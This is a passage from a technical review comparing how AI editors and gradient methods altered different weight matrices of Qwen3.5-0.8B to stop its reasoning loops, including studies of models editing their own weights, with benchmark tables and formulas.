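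They also conjecture that the other matrices are responsible for fluent conversation. A 32B model could still hold a conversation when they set the attention output projections to zero in blocks 5 to 30, but it wrote nonsense when they did the same to the query, key or MLP matrices. This evidence is weak, partly because it comes from a few conversations. Zeroing the output projection also removes everything that the query and key projections contribute in that block, so if the model can still converse, those projections cannot be essential to conversation. Zeroing only the queries or keys is probably worse because the heads still produce output, but with the wrong information.

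There is also direct evidence that MLP edits can improve reasoning. Skianis and Likas used AI editors to modify Qwen2.5-1.5B so that it worked through grade-school problems without being told to. Accuracy rose from 40.8 to 59.1 per cent, about what the unedited model scored when told to think step by step. The edit whose effect on the residual stream was most like that instruction's was a rank-one change to a single MLP matrix. Sinii and colleagues trained a steering vector for Qwen2.5-Math-7B that is added to the residual stream after the last block's attention, where it can act only through the MLP and the output layer. It improved the model's performance at mathematics as much as a vector added before that attention.

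## Can edits to different layers cure the same fault?

Qwen3.5-0.8B can write out its reasoning before it answers, but in this thinking mode it usually starts repeating itself and continues until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, about 93 per cent of its answers reach a 32,768-token limit. Researchers and AI editors have reduced these loops by editing different parts of the network, including the first three blocks, two later blocks and the end. Hu and colleagues' AI editor improved the model's mathematics by editing the last block's down-projection. Because the model and the fault stay the same, comparing these edits is a good test of how much the choice of layer matters.

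The unedited model scores badly on MATH-500 because it rarely finishes its answers. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) found that every answer the model finished was correct, but its overall score was only 6.7 per cent. *Steering Out of the Loop* (Yang, Wang and Bai, 2026) found that allowing more tokens hardly helped: with the limit raised to 81,920, the model finished just one of the 454 answers that the lower limit had cut off.

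The loops also depend on the settings. In Kundu's check, none of 256 answers to four easy questions reached the limit with thinking off. With thinking on, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 brought the MATH-500 score to 19.6 per cent. A higher temperature makes the choice of each token more random. Most of the tests below use a temperature of 0.6 and a presence penalty of 1.5, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared in the answer.

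### Astra's edit to two down-projections

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a Python session containing the model's weights and asked it to improve the model's mathematics without gradients. Astra could run the model on up to 50 batches of problems or texts. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but included no instructions for fixing it.

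Barry reconstructed Astra's method from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pairing productive reasoning with a looping version of it. It ran all eight texts through the model and recorded the residual stream at every token. The loop direction $u$ is the difference between the looping and productive averages, scaled to length one, much like Sun and colleagues' direction for reasoning length. Astra used a separate direction for each of the two blocks it edited, but the directions were similar, with an absolute cosine similarity of 0.85.

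Astra then changed 64 of the 3,584 columns in each of two down-projections, those of blocks 15 and 19. If $W$ stands for the 64 chosen columns of one matrix, the edit is

$$W' = W - 6\,u u^\top W.$$

This reverses and enlarges each column's component along $u$ and leaves the rest of the column unchanged. For example, with $u = (1, 0)$, the column $(0.2, 0.7)$ becomes $(-1.0, 0.7)$.

Finding the direction took Astra 15 minutes, but choosing the columns and the multiplier took about eight hours. Removing the loop direction from every column of both matrices, with a multiplier of 1, raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9 to 33 per cent. Multipliers of 2 and 3 gave 43 and 48 per cent. Astra then kept only the 64 columns in each block that wrote the most along $u$ on looping text, increased the multiplier to 6 and reached 55 per cent. Astra also tried a random direction as a control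 and got only 12.5 per cent, so an arbitrary change to these matrices doesn't stop the loops.

Reversing the direction probably works better than removing it because other parts of the network still write along it, and the reversed columns cancel some of that output. Syed's measurements on looping text fit this explanation. The edit reduced the cosine between the residual stream and $u$ from about 0.2 to 0.07 at block 15 and from about 0.25 to 0.10 at block 19.

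In the final test by Takehi and colleagues, the edit raised the MATH-500 score from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent and cut the share of answers that reached the token limit from 93 to 33 per cent. Scores also rose from 13.8 to 67.1 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 21.0 to 62.3 per cent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra had only one run at each budget. Its edits reached just 12.3 per cent on MATH-500 with 10 batches and 14.1 per cent with 25, instead of 50, so it is unclear how reliably Astra would find an edit this good.

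### The edit as a form of steering

Astra's edit to each matrix has rank one, so it always changes the output along $u$, by an amount that depends on the hidden units' activations. Wang and colleagues therefore describe it as a special case of activation steering in which the context sets the strength. In their view, Astra combined existing techniques as a clever researcher would, and did not invent a new way to optimise weights. When they kept Astra's direction but trained the vector that sets the strength, the edit became more effective.

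Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that Astra found the fault by writing Python code and running the model on practice problems, not just by reading raw weights, and that a human engineer could have done the same work. Astra's choice of matrix therefore came from ordinary experiments on the model, though this doesn't make the edit less useful.

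The edit pushes more strongly on looping text, but it also pushes on text that isn't looping. Syed found that in the unedited model, the 64 chosen units in block 15 wrote about 56 per cent more along $u$ on looping text than on finished answers. In block 19 the difference was about 40 per cent.

Barry's linear program, which searches for a key that responds to looping tokens and ignores productive ones, used the same blocks and direction as Astra's edit but edited 8 columns per block instead of 64. It changed 16,291 stored weights, compared with 130,188 for Astra's edit after rounding. Each solution took about a minute with a solver written for graphics processors. The smaller edit scored 51.7 per cent on MATH-500 and 59.7 on IFEval, while Astra's scored 50.9 and 61.9. Most of Astra's 64 columns were therefore unnecessary, although the linear program does not test whether another block or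 kind of matrix would have worked as well.

The source of the direction mattered more. Wang and colleagues found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially more effective direction than the model's real answers did. When Yang and colleagues made an edit of the same form with a direction from the model's own answers, the edited model scored 27.4 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 51.7 per cent for Astra's edit. Barry saw a smaller drop, from 51.7 to 47.8 per cent, when the linear program chose the columns. A better key may partly make up for a less accurate direction, though the two studies could also differ in other ways.

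### A gradient search that chose early attention

Syed searched 150 projection matrices, including those of attention, linear attention and the MLPs in all 24 blocks, rather than choosing one in advance. For training data, Syed had the unedited model answer 7,498 mathematics problems with thinking off, kept its correct answers and rewrote them in the format of thinking mode. Syed then measured the gradient for every weight on this data and trained only the weights with the largest total gradients.

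In the smaller edits, most of the changed weights were in the attention output projections of blocks 0 to 2. They were in columns with nearly constant inputs, where an edit acts much like a bias. Of the 1,398 weights in one edit, 888 were in just four such columns.

The way gradients add up explains why a search of this kind finds such columns. For the weight from input $c$ to output $i$, the gradient over a batch of tokens is

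$$g_{ic} = \sum_t \delta_{i,t}\,a_{c,t},$$

where $\delta_{i,t}$ is the error signal at the output and $a_{c,t}$ is the input. If the input is always close to $\mu$, the gradient is about $\mu \sum_t \delta_{i,t}$, so error signals that call for the same shift at every token add up. If the input often changes sign, many of them cancel. Syed's examples all called for roughly the same shift, towards finishing sooner. A large gradient shows where a small change has the most immediate effect on the training data, which need not be where the best edit is.

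With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the unedited model scored 15.4 per cent on MATH-500. Training 140 weights raised the score to 39.0 per cent, training 1,398 raised it to 42.9 per cent, and training 139,750 raised it to 45.5 per cent. Fifty training examples were enough to score about 40 per cent.

Syed also trained weights at random positions. With 1,398 such weights, the model scored 16.3 per cent, hardly better than before. With 139,750, it scored 43.4 per cent, almost as much as with the same number of weights chosen by gradient. Position therefore mattered a great deal for the small edit and very little for the large one, although Syed tested no sizes in between. Astra's edit covers 131,072 positions, nearly as many as Syed's large edit, so it doesn't by itself show that Astra found a special place in the network.

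In this control, gradient descent could still adjust the values at the random positions until they had a useful effect, whereas Astra's random direction was arbitrary and stayed fixed. Together, the two controls suggest that a large enough edit can go almost anywhere, as long as it writes something useful.

Other sites worked besides the best small one. When Syed split the 1,398-weight edit, the 888 weights in the four nearly constant columns scored about 25 per cent on their own, and the remaining 510 scored about 33 per cent. The model finished about 65 of the 500 answers with either part alone and about 340 with both. It seems to stop looping only when the push from the edit exceeds some threshold, and weights in different places can contribute to that push.

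### Claude's edit at the output

Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor. Claude chose another site, the final normalisation and the output layer. After 10, 25 and 50 batches of practice, the edited model scored 51.4, 55.2 and 58.1 per cent on MATH-500.

The 50-batch edit multiplied the gain of the final normalisation by 0.68. It also multiplied by 0.7 the output rows for four versions of "Wait", a word that often begins a repeated passage, and by 1.25 the row for the end-of-thinking marker. These edits changed only 6,144 weights, but they also altered the input vectors of those tokens, because the output layer and the embedding table share the same weights.

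Scaling the normalisation has almost the same effect as changing the sampling settings. Suppose the model gives token $t$ the score $z_t$, and let $c_t$ be 1 if the token has already appeared and 0 otherwise. With temperature $T$, presence penalty $p$ and a scale of $s$, the input to the softmax is

$$\frac{s z_t - p c_t}{T} = \frac{z_t - (p/s)\,c_t}{T/s}.$$

A scale of 0.68 is therefore equivalent to raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.88 and the presence penalty from 1.5 to 2.21. To find out how much this contributed, Kundu tested the normalisation change by itself. The model scored 20.9 per cent on MATH-500 with a scale of 0.68, and 22.1 per cent with the scale of 0.6 that Claude had used in its other two runs. The normalisation change produced about a third of the gain on MATH-500 and nearly all of the gain on IFEval. The rest of the MATH-500 gain came from making "Wait" less likely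 and the end of thinking more likely.

In the 10-batch run, a software fault prevented Claude from saving changes to the embedding table, so it tried to get the same effect by editing other layers. It removed 35 per cent of the "Wait" component from the attention and MLP output matrices of blocks 20 to 23, and strengthened the end-of-thinking component in the last MLP's output. This edit changed 18.5 million weights, and the model still scored 51.4 per cent. The repair therefore did not require editing the output layer, although that was a convenient place to make it.

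Claude considered editing a loop direction, as Astra had, but decided against it. Kundu's practice tool gave average activations for answers that reached the limit and for answers that finished. Claude reasoned that the difference between these averages would reflect ordinary reasoning and problem difficulty as well as looping. Astra's paired texts avoid much of this problem because both versions contain the same reasoning.

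None of Claude's edits cured the model completely. Exact repetition fell from 90 per cent of answers to between 1 and 7 per cent, but 29 to 39 per cent still ran out of tokens. Most of those answers now contained long reasoning that didn't repeat itself.

### How the edits compare

The table lists scores on MATH-500. For the edits that use gradients, the number of weights is the number of positions trained.

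| Edit | Site | Weights changed | Score (%) | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's, tested by Takehi and colleagues | Down-projections, blocks 15 and 19 | 131,072 | 48.1 | 32,768 |
| Linear program, Barry | Down-projections, blocks 15 and 19 | 16,291 | 51.7 | 32,768 |
| Claude's, 50 batches, Kundu | Final normalisation and output layer | 6,144 | 58.1 | 32,768 |
| Claude's, 10 batches, Kundu | Final normalisation and output matrices of blocks 20 to 23 | 18,519,147 | 51.4 | 32,768 |
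| Gradient search, Syed | Mostly attention output projections, blocks 0 to 2 | 140 | 39.0 | 4,096 |
| Gradient search, Syed | Mostly attention output projections, blocks 0 to 2 | 1,398 | 42.9 | 4,096 |
| The same edit, Syed | Mostly attention output projections, blocks 0 to 2 | 1,398 | 45.7 | 32,768 |
| Random positions, Syed | Anywhere in the projection matrices | 139,750 | 43.4 | 4,096 |

One can't rank the layers from these scores because the test protocols differ. Syed's tests at 4,096 tokens used no presence penalty and gave credit for some unfinished answers, while the 32,768-token test of the same edit required the model to finish. Astra's edit alone has scored 48.1, 50.9 and 51.7 per cent in different tests, and in Syed's it scored 52.1 or 55.7, depending on whether unfinished answers counted. A difference of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one layer is better to edit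 than another.

The token limit can change which edit scores higher. Under Astra's sampling settings, Syed's 1,398-weight edit scored 39.5 per cent within 4,096 tokens and Astra's scored 6.7 per cent. Astra's edit still scored lower at 16,000 tokens but scored higher by 32,768.

The comparison also changes the matrix type, the block and the method at once. No one has applied Astra's direction to the attention output projections of blocks 15 and 19, or run Syed's gradient search on the down-projections alone. The results show that several sites can work, but not which is best for a given method.

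The repairs may also carry over differently to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Syed found that the unedited model finished its reasoning within 4,096 tokens on 61 problems. It did so on 105 with Astra's edit and on 36 with Syed's gradient edit of 139,750 weights. Accuracy was 27.4 per cent before any edit, 32.3 with Astra's edit and 23.8 with Syed's, though these accuracy differences could be due to chance.

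### Why two edits work better together

Syed added the 139,750-weight gradient edit, at half strength, to Astra's edit. The combined model scored 62.2 per cent on MATH-500, about 10 points more than Astra's edit alone, and used about half as many tokens. The next table shows how the two edits complement each other, with only finished answers counted as correct.

| Edit | Answers finished (%) | Finished answers correct (%) | Score (%) | Average tokens |
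|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's | 67.8 | 76.8 | 52.1 | 21,966 |
| Gradient edit, 1,398 weights | 87.6 | 52.2 | 45.7 | 6,861 |
| Astra's with the 139,750-weight edit at half strength | 91.8 | 67.8 | 62.2 | 11,523 |

The score is the share of answers that finish multiplied by the share of finished answers that are correct. Astra's edit lets the model reason for a long time, and many answers still hit the token limit. Syed's edits make it stop early, often with a wrong answer. At half strength, Syed's edits leave most of the long reasoning in place but still end most answers before the limit.

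Applying the gradient edit at full strength removed this advantage. Only 0.5 per cent of the combined model's answers reached the limit, but the median answer shrank to 1,068 tokens and the score fell to 49.7 per cent. The model with only the half-strength edit scored 46.7 per cent, so the gain needed both edits.

The edits hardly interfere with each other. Only 58 of the weights that Syed trained were ones that Astra had changed. In the smaller gradient edit, the four main columns also write vectors nearly perpendicular to Astra's loop direction.

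Accuracy on finished answers can mislead, because a model that finishes fewer problems may be finishing the easier ones. That doesn't explain the combined result, since the combined model finished slightly more answers than the model with the 1,398-weight edit and was still right more often. The 62.2 per cent is probably a little too high, because Syed chose the best of three strengths on MATH-500 itself. At quarter strength the combined model scored 59.8 per cent, still well above either edit alone.

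### Release of an ability the model already had

Several critics argue that the edits let the model use an ability it already had. Maier describes Astra's edit as removing an obstacle, and Hennara and colleagues call the looping model a "pathological baseline". Takehi and colleagues largely agree, and their control supports this. Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, scored 6.8 per cent on MATH-500 before editing and at most 7.7 after Astra's edits. In Kundu's replication, Claude's edit to the same model lowered its score from 9.2 to 8.3 per cent.

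Yang and colleagues tested the argument by trying to stop the loops without editing any weights. The table compares some of their changes with Astra's edit.

| Change to Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 (%) | GSM8K (%) | Average tokens on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 13.7 | 30,900 |
| Temperature of 1.0 | 17.6 | 33.2 | 29,600 |
| Repetition penalty | 22.8 | 43.1 | 27,000 |
| End thinking after 8,192 tokens | 33.4 | 53.7 | 10,900 |
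| Raise the score of the end-of-thinking marker | 39.6 | 58.2 | 18,800 |
| Thinking off | 48.6 | 58.1 | 8,300 |
| Astra's edit | 51.7 | 67.6 | 21,900 |

Turning thinking off recovered 93 per cent of the edit's gain on MATH-500 and 82 per cent on GSM8K, but only 56 per cent on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Similarly, Syed's gradient edits made thinking mode about as accurate as thinking off at 4,096 tokens, and they did not improve the model's mathematics when thinking was off.

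A higher score could still include some newly solved problems, so Yang and colleagues gave the unedited model 32 more attempts at each of the 426 MATH-500 problems that it had failed to finish in any of four attempts. These new attempts used eight changes to how the model generates text. The problems that the unedited model then solved at least once accounted for 97.7 per cent of the edited model's correct answers on this set.

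That left 101 problems that none of the 32 attempts had solved. The edited model solved 36 of these problems when given 32 attempts, while the unedited model with thinking off solved 55 when given another 32. The edited model still solved fewer at equal numbers of finished answers, and the result was the same on GSM8K.

To check this test's sensitivity, Yang and colleagues trained the small model on correct solutions from the 9B model, which should have taught it something. The test detected an improvement on GSM8K but not on MATH-500, so it could miss a modest new ability and is better evidence against a large one.

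If the model already had the ability, that helps explain why edits at such different sites worked. An edit only had to move the model out of its loop, whether by adding a constant vector in the first blocks, writing against a loop direction in later ones, or making "Wait" less likely at the output. An edit meant to supply missing knowledge or skill would have to do much more, so success at these sites is little evidence of where to make that kind of edit.

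Astra's edit gives a more reliable single answer than the simpler remedies. Counting only finished answers, it beat the best change to text generation by 3.1 points on MATH-500 and 9.3 on GSM8K. But it used 2.6 times as many tokens as the unedited model with thinking off on MATH-500, and 7.8 times as many on GSM8K. Yang and colleagues also took a majority vote over four shorter answers from the unedited model with thinking off, using no more tokens in total than the edited model. The vote scored 56.1 per cent on MATH-500, 4.4 points more than Astra's edit. The two were about equal on GSM8K, and the edit was still 5.5 points ahead on the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions.

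## Why do AI editors often choose the down-projection of the last block?

Hu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra edit Qwen3.5-0.8B to improve its mathematics in three separate searches, and each time GPT-6 Astra changed the down-projection of the last block. Claude Opus 5.5 repeatedly chose the same matrix when it edited the same model for biology problems. The most likely reason is that no later block transforms this matrix's output, so an editor can use it to change the scores of particular words directly. Rules against editing the output layer probably contributed. But with other tasks, models and tools, AI editors mostly chose other parts of the network.

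### How often editors chose it

Hu and colleagues ran 16 searches, one for each of two Qwen models on each of seven tests, plus two repeats for mathematics in the smaller model. They list one edit from each search. Astra submitted ten of these edits. In the other six searches, it found a promising candidate but went back to the original weights because it could not confirm the gain on fresh questions.

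The table counts the edits that changed each kind of matrix. Two edits changed both a down-projection and an attention output projection, so both rows include them.

| Matrix changed | All 16 edits | The 10 that Astra submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Any down-projection | 10 | 7 |
| Down-projection of the last block | 5 | 4 |
| Attention output projection | 7 | 5 |
| Query projection (gate rows only) | 1 | 0 |

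Astra favoured down-projections, but only five of its ten down-projection edits touched the one in the last block. Three of the five came from the repeated mathematics searches. The fourth, a rejected edit for medical questions, doubled 21 columns across eight blocks, including nine in the last. The fifth, for science problems, changed six columns of the last down-projection in the 9B model.

In the 0.8B model, Astra edited the attention output projection of block 15 as often as the last down-projection, in four of nine edits. The four attention edits were for four different tests, and one of them produced the largest gain in the study, raising the IFEval score from 21.4 to 58.1 per cent. So the last down-projection stands out for mathematics in the 0.8B model, but not for every task. For mathematics in the 9B model, Astra tried editing a column in block 21 of 32 but rejected the edit. That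 model already scored 97.7 per cent on MATH-500, so it had little room to improve.

The biology edits come from *Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology* (Sato, 2026). Claude could study 50 practice problems with worked solutions and test the target model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, up to ten times. Qwen could run Python code while solving the problems. All four of Claude's initial edits changed the last block's down-projection, and three changed nothing else. The smallest edit changed 1,019 weights, about as many as in one column. Sato made six more edits later but lists the changed matrices only for the first four.

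| Blocks changed | Weights changed | Correct answers out of 150, before → after | Repeated Python calls, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 1,019 | 16 → 23 | 459 → 433 |
| 23 | 64,409 | 16 → 23 | 460 → 242 |
| 23 | 616,799 | 16 → 32 | 456 → 318 |
| 12 to 23 | 51,892,555 | 16 → 22 | 459 → 51 |

These counts include correct answers in the wrong format. The last edit changed 12 down-projections and 12 attention output projections. It stopped far more of the repetition than the other edits but did not produce more correct answers. Editing more blocks did not improve accuracy here, but the comparison is weak because Claude made only one edit of this kind.

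Two editors working on two subjects chose the same matrix, so the choice is probably not a quirk of one editor. But both were editing the same small model, whose repetitive output lowered its scores in both subjects.

### A direct path to word scores

The vector $h$ that leaves the last block passes through only the final normalisation and the output layer. If $E_t$ is token $t$'s row in the output layer and $1+\gamma$ is the normalisation's gain, the score of the token is

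$$z_t = \frac{r(t)\cdot h}{\text{RMS}(h)}, \qquad r(t) = E_t \odot (1+\gamma).$$

The vector $r(t)$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises token $t$'s score. An editor can calculate it from the weights without running the model. Adding $cu$ to $h$ changes the score by $c\,(r(t)\cdot u)/\text{RMS}(h)$, apart from the effect of a usually small change in $\text{RMS}(h)$. This calculation would be unreliable for an edit in an earlier block, because later blocks would transform $u$ before it reached the output layer.

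The output of the last down-projection also never reaches an attention head, because the attention in its block runs before the MLP. For a fixed text, editing this matrix changes the next-token scores at each position but leaves all activations earlier in the network unchanged. The edit can affect the rest of an answer only by changing which tokens the model picks.

Even so, an edit of this kind can change how a model solves a problem, because a different word early in the code can lead to a different program. In one of Sato's examples, the original model calculated the entropy of a DNA sequence from raw letter counts and got −46.4. With one of the edits confined to block 23, the model divided each count by the length of the sequence and got the correct answer, 2 bits.

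The edit more often helped the model submit a right answer than correct a calculation. Of the 64 cases in which only the edited model gave the right answer, the original model had computed the right value but failed to submit it in 36, and the edited model corrected the calculation in 13. The corrected calculation in the entropy example may have been luck. Over ten edited models and ten random seeds, correct calculations on that problem went from 31 to 30 out of 100, while correct final answers rose from 10 to 15. On a problem about DNA melting temperature, correct calculations fell from 60 to 22, yet correct final answers rose from 0 to 18.

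### How the column-507 edit works

The most successful mathematics edit by Hu and colleagues' editor shows how useful the direct path can be. Astra chose five words that often signal doubt ("Wait", "However", "But", "Maybe" and "Perhaps") and eight that often signal progress ("Therefore", "Thus", "So", "Now", "The", "First", "Next" and "Let"). It then took the difference between the average directions of the two groups, scaled to length one:

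$$d = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{w\,\in\,\text{doubt}} r(w) \;-\; \frac{1}{8}\sum_{w\,\in\,\text{progress}} r(w), \qquad u = \frac{d}{\|d\|}.$$

Astra subtracted $u$ from column 507. When hidden unit 507 fires with activation $a_{507}$, the average score of the doubt words therefore changes, relative to that of the progress words, by

$$-\,\frac{a_{507}\,\|d\|}{\text{RMS}(h)}.$$

A positive activation makes the model less likely to reconsider and more likely to move on. The edit changed 1,023 stored weights and raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 8.35 to 37.80 per cent.

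Astra started outside the last block. The table shows some of its trials on 48 practice problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer.

| Change to the model | Correct answers out of 48 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Halve the output of head 7 in block 15 | 9 |
| Remove head 5 in block 23 | 5 |
| Project a repetition direction out of the MLPs of blocks 16 to 19 | 8 |
| Switch off 24 hidden units linked to repetition | 10 |
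| Redirect column 40 in block 23 | 1 |
| Subtract $u$ from column 507 in block 23 | 20 |
| Add $0.5u$ to column 507 | 0 |
| Use a random direction in column 507 instead | 10 |
| Switch off hidden unit 507 | 4 |

Differences of two or three answers could easily be chance, but the column-507 edit is clearly better than the rest, so Astra had experimental evidence for choosing this matrix. The failure at column 40 shows that editing the right matrix is not enough. The trials don't isolate the effect of the block, because Astra used different directions in the middle of the network.

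Switching off unit 507 did not help, so the unit was probably not causing the loops. Astra instead used it as a trigger for writing something new. The trigger was crude, and when Astra compared useful reasoning with repeated doubts, it noted that the edit did not perfectly distinguish between them.

The strength of the edit also mattered. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the model solved 7 of the 48 problems before the edit and 28 after it. It solved only 22 when Astra subtracted half as much and 18 when Astra subtracted twice as much. When the part of $u$ that affects the closing token was removed, the model still solved 25, so the edit does not work mainly by ending the model's thinking early, which the rules prohibited.

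### The two dense edits

In the other two mathematics searches, Astra built a key from the whole activation vector instead of one hidden unit. For both edits, it removed from $u$ any component along $r(t)$ for protected tokens, including digits, so that the write has no direct effect on those tokens' scores. Preventing that effect is this simple only in the last block.

| Edit | When it acts most strongly | Words it targets | Stored weights changed | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
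|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column 507 | When hidden unit 507 fires | Five doubt words, against eight progress words | 1,023 | 29.45 |
| First dense edit | In late rounds of repeated checking | Four versions of "Wait" | 1,037,572 | 5.00 |
| Second dense edit | Just before a late "Wait" | "Wait" | 1,981,083 | 27.30 |

For the second dense edit, Astra calculated how strong the write had to be. It scaled the key $v$ so that $v\cdot a$ averages 1 just before a late "Wait", and multiplied the write by

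$$\kappa = \frac{\text{RMS}(h)}{|u\cdot r(\text{Wait})|},$$

using a typical value of $\text{RMS}(h)$ from looping text. Since $u$ points away from "Wait", the word's score falls by $\kappa\,|u\cdot r(\text{Wait})|/\text{RMS}(h)$, which is 1. At a temperature of 0.6, this makes "Wait" about 5.3 times less likely relative to a protected token such as a digit.

Astra used a fixed multiplier of 0.1 for the first dense edit, which may have been too weak. Both edits cover the whole matrix, but fewer of the first edit's changes survived rounding, which suggests they were smaller. The two edits also used different keys, so strength may not be the only reason for the gap. Hu and colleagues point out that the number of changed weights is a poor predictor of the result.

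They also tried the column-507 edit on tests it was not made for. On SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, the score rose from 1.4 to 21.5 per cent. That was higher than the 18.5 per cent from the edit Astra made specifically for SciBench, which changed three attention heads and one column. IFEval rose from 21.4 to 33.6 per cent, well short of the 58.1 per cent from the attention edit in block 15. Scores stayed at zero on scientific coding and on 64 hard competition problems from Astra's own practice set. These results are consistent with the edit repairing a fault that affects several tests, but the last block was not always the best place to edit.

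### Existing functions of the last block

Sato cites two studies suggesting that the last MLP already helps control how certain a model is about its next word. Lad and colleagues deleted and swapped blocks and found that next-word predictions were sensitive to changes near the end of the network. They proposed that the final block helps refine the probabilities. Stolfo and colleagues found individual hidden units in the last MLP that influence the model's confidence, including when it continues a repeated sequence.

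Through the final normalisation, a hidden unit can make the model less certain without favouring any particular word. Suppose the unit writes along a direction that the output layer hardly responds to, and this increases $\text{RMS}(h)$ by a quarter. Every score then shrinks to 0.8 of its original value, which has the same effect as raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.75. A higher temperature reduces looping in this model, so an edit to the last down-projection might work partly by making the model less certain.

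Astra's controls suggest that lowering the model's confidence was not the main effect of the column-507 edit. If lower confidence were enough, a random vector of the same length should have helped about as much as $u$. The random vector gave 10 correct answers, hardly more than the original model's 6, while $u$ gave 20. But Astra tested only one random vector, and no one has measured how the edit changes the model's confidence. Sato presents the earlier findings as a reason to investigate edits in block 23, not as an explanation of those edits.

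### Did the rules steer the editors?

Hu and colleagues barred Astra from editing the embeddings, output layer and final normalisation. Of the linear layers it could still edit, the last down-projection was the closest to the word scores. When Kundu allowed Claude to edit the output layer and final normalisation of the same model, it did so in every run. When the goal is to make "Wait" less likely, an AI editor may choose whichever part of the model affects the word scores most directly, among those it is allowed to edit.

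Sato does not say whether Claude was allowed to edit the output layer in the biology experiment. If it was, the ban on editing that layer cannot explain why Claude chose the down-projection there. Editing the down-projection has one advantage over rescaling a word's output row, because the edit's key can come from the 3,584 hidden-unit activations.

The tools may also have made down-projections an easier choice. Astra could request the inputs of any block's down-projection, which are what an editor needs to build a key, but it could get detailed attention data for at most two short texts at a time. This difference could explain a general preference for down-projections, but not a preference for the last one.

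### What models choose when they edit themselves

Two studies of models that edit their own weights show that models under the ban do not always choose the last down-projection. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B a copy of itself to improve at mathematics and barred edits to the same three parts of the network. Editing a block's output matrices was especially convenient because the model could use helper functions that found these matrices and removed a chosen direction from them.

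In one session, the model compared its internal states on answers that finished with those on answers that ran out of tokens. The difference was largest in late blocks, so the model first edited the output matrices of blocks 56 and 48 out of 64. These edits mostly made its results worse. It then removed 5 per cent of the corresponding direction from both output matrices of block 8. Accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose only from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent.

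Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions with an extra check on reserved problems before the model could submit an edit. It submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew from the other five.

| Edit that Qwen3.5-27B submitted | Gain on unseen problems (points) |
|---|---|
| Raise the time-step bias by 3.0 in seven linear-attention parts | 0.5 |
| Reverse and enlarge one direction in both output matrices of the last block | 4.0 |
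| Raise the time-step bias by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention parts | 6.6 |

The first gain could be due to chance, but the other two are clear. The second edit included the last down-projection, though the model derived the edit's direction from internal states rather than word scores. The best edit changed no linear layer. It raised the time-step bias, which, according to the model's explanation, makes linear attention forget earlier text faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often.

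In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues tested whether the model could find a fault they had planted. They overwrote eight rows of block 30's down-projection with strong noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy from 58.5 per cent to zero, and told the model only that some values were corrupt. The model compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median and found a ratio of 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others.

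The model then limited extreme weights in that matrix and in 19 others that needed no repair. Accuracy recovered to 33.0 per cent, but it would have recovered to 55.0 per cent if the model had edited only the damaged matrix. The model still found the damaged matrix, which shows that an AI editor can choose a matrix in the middle of the network when the fault is obvious from the weights, whereas looping leaves no such obvious sign in one matrix.

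*Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested a much weaker editor, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which edited itself. The model picked one or two tensors (matrices and smaller sets of weights) from a list of 318 and proposed a simple change. A separate program tested each change on practice questions and kept those that helped. The researchers again barred edits to the embeddings, output layer and final normalisation.

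The order of the list largely determined where the model edited. When the list ran from the first block to the last, 62 per cent of valid edits fell in block 0. When the researchers shuffled it, that share dropped to 2.9 per cent. The model also showed little sign of understanding any of the 318 options, and it explained one successful edit by writing, "The cost of one chair is \$11." It is therefore unsurprising that none of the 24 best edited models had a change to the last block's down-projection, which was only one of those options.

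Some of these edits still worked very well. One raised GSM8K accuracy from 11.8 to 61.0 per cent by changing 48 numbers, including all 16 that set how fast block 0's linear attention forgets. Another raised MATH-500 accuracy from 7.0 to 24.2 per cent by changing only those 16. Ling and colleagues also replaced the AI editor with random choices from a shuffled list. With the same number of attempts, random search reached 32.8 per cent on GSM8K, about the same as the editor's 31.9. On MATH-500, random search found no improvement, while the editor reached 17.3 per cent.

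So even an editor with little understanding can find a useful change far from the output. The last down-projection may have suited Astra because Astra could predict which words the edit would affect, whereas the small model relied on trial and error.

Sato similarly suggests that effects on the next word may be easier to estimate in the last block, but calls the reason for the repeated choice an open question. One proposed test is to check which edits Claude tried and whether their results influenced its next choice. Researchers could also measure the effect of the ban by repeating the same searches with and without access to the output layer. Even one editor facing the same fault does not always choose the last block. Astra, for example, earlier edited blocks 15 and 19 of the same model.

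## What else changes when a down-projection is edited?

Whoever edits a model mostly tests the behaviour the edit was meant to change, so other effects go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. An edit to a down-projection can change what the model says about unrelated subjects, fail when its own subject goes by another name, and leave related facts unchanged. Many edits in a row can ruin the model, and later training can erase edits. Most experiments on these effects vary the block, the method or the size of the change while editing the same kind of matrix, so they can show that those factors matter but not that another matrix would do better.

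### Keys that match too much or too little

When the input to an edited down-projection is $k$, a ROME edit adds $s(k)\,u$ to the output, where

$$s(k) = \frac{k^\top C^{-1} k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

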